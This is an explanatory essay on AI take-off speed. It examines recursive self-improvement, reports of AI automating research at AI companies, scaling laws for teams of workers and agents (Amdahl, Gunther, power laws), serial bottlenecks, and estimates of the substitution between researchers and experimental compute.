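# Can coordination limits and diminishing returns prevent a fast AI take-off?

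## What would a fast AI take-off require, and where could it be held back?

A fast AI take-off is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or a few years, driven by AI itself. People develop AI systems by writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI systems could do that work, a company could run thousands or millions of them on its own chips. Their discoveries would go into the next generation of systems, which would be better at research and so discover more.

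Such a loop can exist without gathering speed, but the terms used to describe it tend to blur the difference. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving the methods that produce their successors, which then improve them further. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, found that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that needs no people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoided this confusion by asking about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. A *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

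Even fully automating research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and needs one year to double the quality of its own software, and each doubling in quality doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, the second will take two years and the third four, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much research as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes this point by sorting possible improvements into tiers of rising difficulty. Real software would eventually hit a ceiling, but the first few doublings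 would still be dramatic.

### From Good's explosion to the complexity brake

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote this sentence as an example of a mistake, because an explosion might not follow if every improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

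Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later defended the idea of an intelligence explosion at length in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. The reaction dies out if each split causes an average of 0.9994 more but grows out of control at 1.0006, and a single extra brick of uranium can make the difference. Yudkowsky argued that a small advance could likewise tip AI research into a "hard take-off", a leap to superhuman ability too quick for anyone to respond to. He cited evolution as evidence that improvements would not dry up. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build things far beyond any chimpanzee's ability, so natural selection seems to have met no diminishing returns along the way.

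*Why AI may not foom* raises good doubts about both arguments. The uranium comparison gives no time scale because it doesn't specify how long one round of AI research takes. In the argument from brains, much of the difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee comes from education. Natural selection could also change the brain's size and wiring, whereas an AI on fixed chips can rewrite only its software.

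Hanson doubted that there were a few deep insights left to find. If AI is mostly a matter of getting many details right, progress comes in small pieces, and since ideas leak between firms through conferences and poached staff, no single project gets far ahead. The LessWrong essay turns this into a calculation. An AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would make progress at their rate. If it arrived in 2080, after eighty years of research, it would add one year's worth of research per year to a stock of eighty, and would need more than fifty years to double its own quality.

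The reasoning has held up better than the number. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. AI companies were rapidly adding staff and chips over that period, so an AI workforce of constant size might not sustain that pace. Still, an AI that only matched today's researchers would start from a pace that is already fast.

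Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, argued, contrary to Good, that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder each further step becomes. He called this the "complexity brake" and cited patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. That is thin evidence, because patent counts don't measure what each invention was worth. The complexity brake is still a serious hypothesis, and it gained a new advocate when language models began to write their own training code.

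### Lossy self-improvement

In April 2025, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, revived Allen's brake in *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to AI 2027. AI 2027 forecasts that ever better coding agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps) will speed up AI progress as much as a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert thought this very unlikely. In Lambert's experience, machine learning research depends on exploring data and acting on hunches, and faster coding helps little with either.

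Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), also in Interconnects, develops that scepticism into the thesis that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will grow along with it and keep progress closer to linear than exponential. According to Lambert, an explosion requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process continues without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three assumptions.

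One source of friction is that only a narrow part of research can be automated. Agents are good at improving a single metric, such as a model's error on test data. But a lower error does not reliably give users a better model, and the best researchers make many ideas work together across many metrics at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also saw immense hype during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, which was supposed to automate model design but never changed the job of researchers.

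Lambert's biggest worry is the number of agents. A researcher who goes from one coding agent to three or four gains a lot. Some people can get value from thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions, so extra agents repeat one another's work. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole.

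Politics could also slow a take-off, because people decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that any company will set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI models to run experiments end to end. Lambert does not consider this friction large, but thinks better models will never remove it.

These claims are the judgement of an experienced practitioner, and some are stronger than others. The point about 300 tasks a day concerns human managers. If an AI can assign the work, the limit needs a separate argument, and Lambert only asserts that the problem "will hit the AI models soon enough as well". The forecast is also less reassuring than its title suggests, since Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years and allows that AI could reach the point of replacing most remote workers without any take-off.

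One commenter on the Interconnects essay called "lossy" a misnomer. The commenter had expected self-improvement that gains on one objective while degrading others, but the essay mostly described structural bottlenecks. Lambert replied that an idea needs a term or it will not catch on. The commenter had a point, and the distinction matters beyond wording. A true loss damages what passes round the loop, as when an instruction is garbled, a lesson disappears, or a model improves at one skill and gets worse at another. A bottleneck only delays the work, so better checking might prevent losses without relieving bottlenecks. Another commenter asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". That is harder to answer, and the place to start is what AI already does inside the companies.

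### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat high as well.

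Using a newer measure that covers research as a whole, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). The share was practically zero at the start of the year, and by August more than 30,000 agents were working there at once, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*. None of the work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

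OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar picture. In mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour; before June, their total had still been below the humans'. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction still matters. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

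Lambert expects people to stay ahead of AI at choosing what to do next, and Anthropic has tested models on this. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer one did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models' judgement is improving but still falls some way short of a good researcher's at their best.

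None of these figures measures progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining it at Anthropic, and their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outsider has had, although the company redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training,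 though researchers see "signs of life".

The gains are smaller for measures closer to AI progress itself: eight times the code, perhaps four times the output, and about twice the progress. These figures cover different months and baselines, so the exact ratios are not reliable, but the pattern is what one would expect if writing code was never the main constraint. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had put the requirement far higher, at roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. The disagreement is about how much of research consists of waiting for experiments and for other people.

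### Delay, a lower top speed, or no acceleration

A limit on research can do three quite different things to a take-off, and arguments on both sides often slide from one to another.

The need for human review can delay a fast take-off. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. It now has an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If tools like this keep improving, the bottleneck will last some months and then disappear.

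A limit can also lower the top speed of research. If some part of the work always stays at human pace, research as a whole can never run faster than a fixed multiple of today's speed. Sceptics usually have this effect in mind, but it gives less protection against a fast take-off than it seems to. A laboratory limited to ten times today's pace would still make a decade's progress in a year, which is a fast take-off by any ordinary standard.

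Friction can prevent self-sustaining acceleration only if it gets worse as AI improves. If agents always waste a tenth of their work, research runs a tenth slower at every stage, but each improvement in the agents still speeds it up by the same proportion, so acceleration continues. If the wasted share grows as the agents multiply, each improvement adds less extra research than the last, and at some point research stops accelerating. Lambert claims that loss and repetition rise with the number of agents, which is the kind of friction that could prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but does not measure how steeply they rise.

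In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. They scored AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared at about 9%, and rising. This fits with METR's doubling, because a company can move twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on new staff and chips for further gains. Even if the gain per point passed 15%, it could fall back below that level. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then runs out of room. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in efficiency.

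Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single measured doubling doesn't show whether it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. That is evidence against an early stall, but a limit that tightens with scale may not be visible at the current scale.

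Evidence that AI is doing more of a company's work may not show in advance whether a take-off will be fast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where experts kept talking past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined productivity multiplying until it explodes, or multiplying and then fizzling out. Others imagined a few hard-to-automate tasks holding back the rest, or progress constantly creating new kinds of work that only people can do. A company on any of these paths could report for years that AI was writing more of its code and leading more of its research.

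## How much faster does a project go with more workers?

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory's research workforce could grow a thousandfold within a few years. No project has grown that much that quickly, so any estimate of the speed-up has to extrapolate a formula far beyond the data behind it. The three formulas in common use give similar results for a team of ten but very different results for a team of ten thousand.

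### Amdahl's law

The oldest formula, and the one Lambert relies on, began as an argument against computers with many processors. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were "housekeeping", which managed the data and apparently had to run in sequence. Better design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. A computer could therefore run only five to seven times as fast, even with unlimited processors for everything else.

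Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the argument is easy to write as one. Let σ be the serial fraction, the share of the job that workers must do one step after another, and let N workers split the rest evenly. Then:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 days, and 5 of those days go to steps that must be done one after another. If 100 workers split the other 95 days of work evenly, they finish in 5.95 days, about 16.8 times as fast as one worker. Ten thousand workers are just under 20 times as fast as one, because no number of workers can finish in less than 5 days.

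The formula leaves out the cost of coordination, so it gives the maximum speed-up for a given serial fraction. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on AI agents. It gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on earlier ones. With tasks assigned in advance, teams gained most when nearly all the tasks were independent and almost nothing when sixteen of the twenty depended on one another. The median speed-up across all runs was 1.36. Even on the mostly independent tasks, teams fell short of Amdahl's limit, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close.

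The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up some kinds of work but not others. According to the blog essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, thinking and routine labour might account for 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, so AI could speed it up at most tenfold. In commercial aviation the share is perhaps 30%, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times. These shares are guesses, and the essay acknowledges that they could change as AI improves. Most appeals to Amdahl's law have this weakness, because the serial fraction depends on how the work is organised, and people can reorganise it.

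### When extra workers slow a project down

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers eventually stop helping but never slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 project, argued however in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called this an "outrageous oversimplification", according to the encyclopedia article *Brooks's law*, but there are two solid reasons for it.

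New staff take time to learn the project, but this matters much less for AI. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a new AI researcher can start with the same weights and context as the existing ones, without years of education or onboarding.

The other reason is communication. N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers have 45 possible channels, a hundred have 4,950 and a thousand have 499,500. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of splitting up the work grows in proportion to N, while the effort of communicating and merging the results grows with N².

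Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, added a term for these pairs to Amdahl's formula and called the result the Universal Scalability Law:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ represents the time workers spend waiting for something they share, and κ represents the work of keeping each pair of workers consistent with each other. With σ at 0.05 and κ at 0.0001, the project reaches its top speed with about 97 workers, when it goes roughly 14 times as fast as with one. With a thousand workers it goes only 6.6 times as fast as with one, and with ten thousand it goes slightly slower than with one.

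Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, likens the extra term to Brooks's law and shows that the peak comes at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers. Because of the square root, a laboratory would have to make κ about ten thousand times smaller to move the peak from 97 workers to 10,000.

Some work can be divided among many workers without this slowdown. In Gunther's classification, searching text in parallel requires neither queueing nor keeping shared data consistent, while updating shared records requires both. A thousand agents could read the research literature without interfering with one another, but they could hardly all edit the same training code at once.

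AI agents get in one another's way. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own tasks, the agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks whose prerequisites were unfinished. The median speed-up fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a similar failure at the coding-tool company Cursor. Twenty agents claimed tasks through a shared file, which each locked while using it. Their combined throughput fell to that of two or three agents, which under Amdahl's law corresponds to a serial fraction of 30 to 47%.

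Other experiments found that larger teams can be less efficient, but did not find a team size at which speed peaks. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, in teams of about eight. But tokens per agent don't measure how quickly a team finishes or how good its work is. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents to twenty lowered efficiency for nearly every model, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most models still completed more tasks in total.

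### The power law in growth economics

Economists who study long-run growth use a formula in which adding researchers always speeds up progress, with no upper limit. If research effort at one moment grows by a factor of N, the rate of progress grows by a factor of N^λ, where λ is the parallelisation exponent. In the simplest model in Jones (2004), *Growth and Ideas*, λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ accounts for whatever makes extra researchers less useful, including duplicated ideas. With λ at 0.7, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by about 62%, whether from ten researchers to twenty or from one million to two million.

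The table shows the speed-up over a single worker under each formula.

| Workers | Amdahl's law (σ = 0.05) | Universal Scalability Law (σ = 0.05, κ = 0.0001) | Power law (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 126 |
| 10,000 | just under 20 | 0.95 | 631 |

Experiments on small teams can't settle which column is right. Growing from five workers to ten multiplies a team's speed by 1.66 under Amdahl's law and by 1.62 under the power law, and few experiments could detect that difference. Growing from 1,000 workers to 2,000 still adds 62% under the power law but only 1% under Amdahl's law. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six AI agents planning routes for robots searched about twice as fast as one, at the median. That result fits a λ of 0.39 and a serial fraction of 40% equally well. With those values, a thousand agents would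 be about 14 times as fast as one under the power law and 2.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law.

Under the power law, each doubling of the AI workforce speeds up the project by the same percentage. Under Amdahl's law, that percentage shrinks towards zero, and under Gunther's, further doublings eventually slow the project down. Only Amdahl's and Gunther's laws describe the worsening friction that could prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

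Most forecasts assume the power law. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a constant exponent for diminishing returns to labour. Trammell objects that standard growth models apply such an exponent however much research effort is added, even though the tools available at any time limit how much can be useful at once. The exponent's value also matters. According to the forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, cutting it from 0.7 to 0.1 in a 2023 take-off model delays full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings and by two years under its aggressive settings.

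Human projects are much larger than most experiments with agents, but researchers disagree even about whether their exponent is above or below 1. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) examined 164 open-source software projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors and found that output grew with an exponent of about 1.5. Taken literally, this means a thousand contributors would produce over 30,000 times as much as one. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) found the opposite in 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Output per member fell as teams grew, and on six of eight measures it was highest for a team of one.

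*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) examines how biases in measuring productivity affect this dispute. One obvious source of bias is that successful projects attract contributors, which can make large teams look productive when the success came first. The GitHub result doesn't confirm Brooks's law, because total output can keep rising while output per member falls, as it does under the power law whenever λ is between 0 and 1.

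### Hierarchies and supervisors

Organisations avoid most of the N(N − 1)/2 channels by having people report to supervisors. If each supervisor oversees ten people, a thousand workers need a hundred supervisors, ten managers and one director. This reduces the number of channels from a possible 499,500 to 1,110, but a message between workers in different branches may have to go up three layers and down three. Even so, a workforce a thousand times larger needs only three more layers.

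Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this, with one agent coordinating several specialists. Their teams delivered 84% of the functions that the tasks required, while MetaGPT, an older system in which agents play different job roles, delivered 51%. However, their teams took nearly six times as long as MetaGPT. In a comparison with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, the coordinated team scored 86% and Claude Code scored 82%. The team was a third slower on average, mostly because of one task.

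After its experiment with locks failed, Cursor got much further with a new arrangement, which Fortune (2026) described in January as an "orchestra" of planners, workers and judges. The planners divide up the project and can create sub-planners for particular areas, while the workers carry out tasks without talking to one another. Hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The experiment shows that hundreds of agents can work on one project, but Lin doesn't compare them with a smaller team, so we don't know how much faster they were. The engineers also tried giving one role the job of checking quality and resolving conflicts, but found that it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

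A supervisor whom everyone has to wait for acts as a serial fraction. Gunther derives this from a model of one repairman serving many machines. Suppose each AI agent works alone for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of a supervisor's time. The supervisor can handle only 20 agents an hour, and any more just lengthen the queue. In Gunther's formula, the serial fraction is σ = S/(S + Z), where S is the time with the supervisor and Z is the time working alone. Here σ is 3/60, or 5%, so the ceiling is the same twentyfold speed-up as before.

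The researcher in Lambert's Interconnects essay, who goes from 3 agents to 30 and then to 300, would quickly hit this ceiling. With a serial fraction of 5%, the three teams do the work of about 3, 12 and 19 agents if all the agents ask for help at once, or 3, 20 and 20 if they take turns perfectly. The ceiling would rise to 161 if the agents could work for eight hours between three-minute checks. But a day's work usually takes longer to review than an hour's, and if review time grows in proportion, the ceiling stays at 20.

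In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) instead models supervision as a fixed amount of attention that a research leader divides among projects. A project that gets less attention produces less, but it doesn't stop. The leader does best by giving each project attention in proportion to the work that goes into it. Total output then follows the economists' power law, growing as a power of total work with an exponent that Fourie assumes to be between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.6, each tenfold increase in agents, such as from 3 to 30 or from 30 to 300, multiplies output by about four. If every agent had to wait for supervision, output would follow Amdahl's law instead.

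Both kinds exist in a laboratory. A rule that a person must approve every change to the code works like the repairman, while advice on which ideas look promising is closer to Fourie's model. But with 300 agents, one person working an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which seems too little to keep them all on useful work. Fourie's model also implies that AI will first enlarge human research teams and then shrink them. In the most automatable fields, they would shrink to a single researcher directing machines. Data up to 2025 show no detectable effect on team size, which Fourie attributes to researchers having only just begun to use coding agents.

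If AI models supervise the agents, a laboratory can add supervisors as fast as it adds agents, as Cursor did with its sub-planners. Only decisions that must go to the top then remain serial. The blog post *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015) advises leaders of growing companies to delegate well, which lowers σ in Gunther's formula, and to involve as few people as possible in each decision, which lowers κ.

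Better agents could make coordination harder as long as people still have to fit the results together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the more one person's agents produce, the more everyone else has to integrate, so each extra person adds more coordination work as agents improve. It calls this the "AI-era Brooks's Law". By this reasoning, five engineers with the best agents could match fifty without any, and a company would do better with several small teams than one large one. The coordination work per extra person would stop growing in this way if agents also did the integration.

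### Gustafson's reply

All these calculations assume that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that outside academic research almost nobody uses a bigger computer that way. People use it to solve a bigger problem in about the same time, for instance by simulating a physical object in finer detail. Serial steps such as loading the program take no longer than before, while the parallel part grows with the number of processors. If s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then:

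speed-up = N − s(N − 1)

Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors and achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. Putting those shares into Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of about 200 at most. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two laws are consistent because Gustafson measured the serial share of the running time on 1,024 processors, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the share on one processor. The enlarged problem would have taken about a thousand times as long on one processor, with the same amount of serial work, so its serial share by Amdahl's definition was only four to eight millionths.

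A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers could likewise take on more research instead of rushing one project. This helps whenever a wider search is useful. A laboratory that tests 10,000 ways of filtering its training data will probably find a better one than a laboratory that tests ten, and with enough chips it can do so in the same amount of time.

Gustafson's reply helps much less when researchers need one particular result before they can go on. A fast take-off depends on how soon the next generation of AI is ready, and a laboratory can't make up for a late result by producing other results. More research also doesn't always mean more progress. A simulation can use every extra calculation to add detail, but Trammell notes that a second team adds almost nothing if it repeats the first team's discovery.

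A job with no serial part is "not a job but several", in the words of the software blog Wide Awake Developers (2018). A thousand separate research projects fit that description until someone wants to combine their results into a better model. Then a person or agent has to find out which of the improvements work together, and that can't begin until the results are in.

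## Why can AI research not be done all at once?

AI research takes time partly because many of its steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell illustrates this with engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, before output rises. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

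*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. To train a model, a laboratory adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of updates, and each update starts from the weights the last one left. Many chips can share the work of one update, but they can't start the next until it is finished. Researchers also choose each experiment based on the last one's result, and some improvements build on earlier ones. The Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, uses "residual connections", which carry signals past some of a network's layers. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that this idea owed a lot to work on computer vision.

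Running more experiments at once can reduce the waiting. Suppose researchers want to know how large each update can be before training becomes unstable, and there are 1,024 possible answers. If they run one experiment at a time, each result halves the range, so they need ten rounds. With 31 experiments at once they need two rounds, and with 1,023 they need only one. Saving those nine rounds takes about a hundred times as many experiments, which may be worth it. But if a project involves twenty decisions with ten options each, and the best option always depends on the earlier choices, trying every combination at once would take 10²⁰ experiments.

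Trammell considers the extreme case by asking why a laboratory with enough chips couldn't try every possible model and keep the best. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all. This rules out replacing research with brute force. But a real laboratory would test only the most promising options, and the calculation doesn't measure how much time that could save.

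### Problems that resist parallel computation

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems extra processors can speed up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine learning. The paper compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Many people can fill in the easy puzzles at once, but in the hard one each number depends on the others, so extra people hardly help.

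The formal definition uses a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's width is the number of gates that work at the same time, and its depth is the number of steps in a row. A problem counts as parallel if some circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a power of the input's size, N, and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N. Otherwise it is inherently serial. If the depth is (log₂ N)², for example, an input of a thousand symbols takes about 100 steps and an input of a million takes about 400.

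Predicting Rule 110 seems to be inherently serial. Rule 110 is a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. These rules can reproduce any computation, so there is no known general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Predicting exactly where a large number of colliding particles will end up also seems to be inherently serial, and Liu and colleagues propose that mathematical question answering and long sequences of decisions are too. These claims all assume that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently have no fast parallel solution, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

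Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't show that AI research as a whole is inherently serial. The theory is about solving a problem's hardest cases exactly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or give close enough answers. A researcher doesn't need to predict every weight in a future model, only roughly how well it will perform. The theory also measures the number of steps rather than how long they take. A chip that performs a billion steps a second finishes a chain of a million steps in a millisecond, so a chain matters for take-off speed only if its steps are slow.

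The theory does apply to the thinking of AI systems that do research. A Transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each piece of text it produces, so it has to write out its reasoning to work through a long problem. Extra copies of the model can try other approaches, but they don't shorten the chain of reasoning.

### Experimental compute

Running experiments at the same time requires enough chips for all of them. *Experimental compute* is the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas, rather than to run AI researchers or train the final model. It already makes up most of the computing power that AI companies use for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the stock of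 chips stays the same, each researcher can test very little.

How much this slows progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a formula of this kind:

rate of improvement = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experimental compute, and L is the work of human or AI researchers. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort, in which γ is the weight on compute. λ is the parallelisation exponent, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and θ is a constant.

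The most important number is ε, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to staff by ε%. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms increase labour (L) while compute (K) stays fixed. If ε is above 1, labour can replace compute, and a software intelligence explosion happens if λ is greater than β. If ε is exactly 1, λ(1 − γ) must be greater than β, which is a stricter requirement. If ε is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion happens only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

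The ceiling on research speed could still be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast research could go on today's chips with unlimited AI researchers, giving labour and compute equal weight. But Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, and giving it that weight in the same formula makes the ceilings much lower.

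| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, compute weighted two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, the research could reach at most about six times today's speed. Forethought finds any limit below ten times implausible, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process, none of which has much of an equivalent in a washing-machine factory. It therefore expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, a range based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement.

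### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments may have to grow with the models, to nearly the size of the biggest training runs. They replaced K with the number of experiments of that size a company could run, which is its experimental compute divided by its training compute, adjusted for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that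 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because the prices of computing and of experiments moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing got much cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests they were substituting it for labour. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't replace experiments with labour.

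Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends only on how the companies' headcount moved with prices and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experimental compute in 2024 was nine times its training compute, not a third of it, although the two figures may not define experiments in the same way. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

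Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

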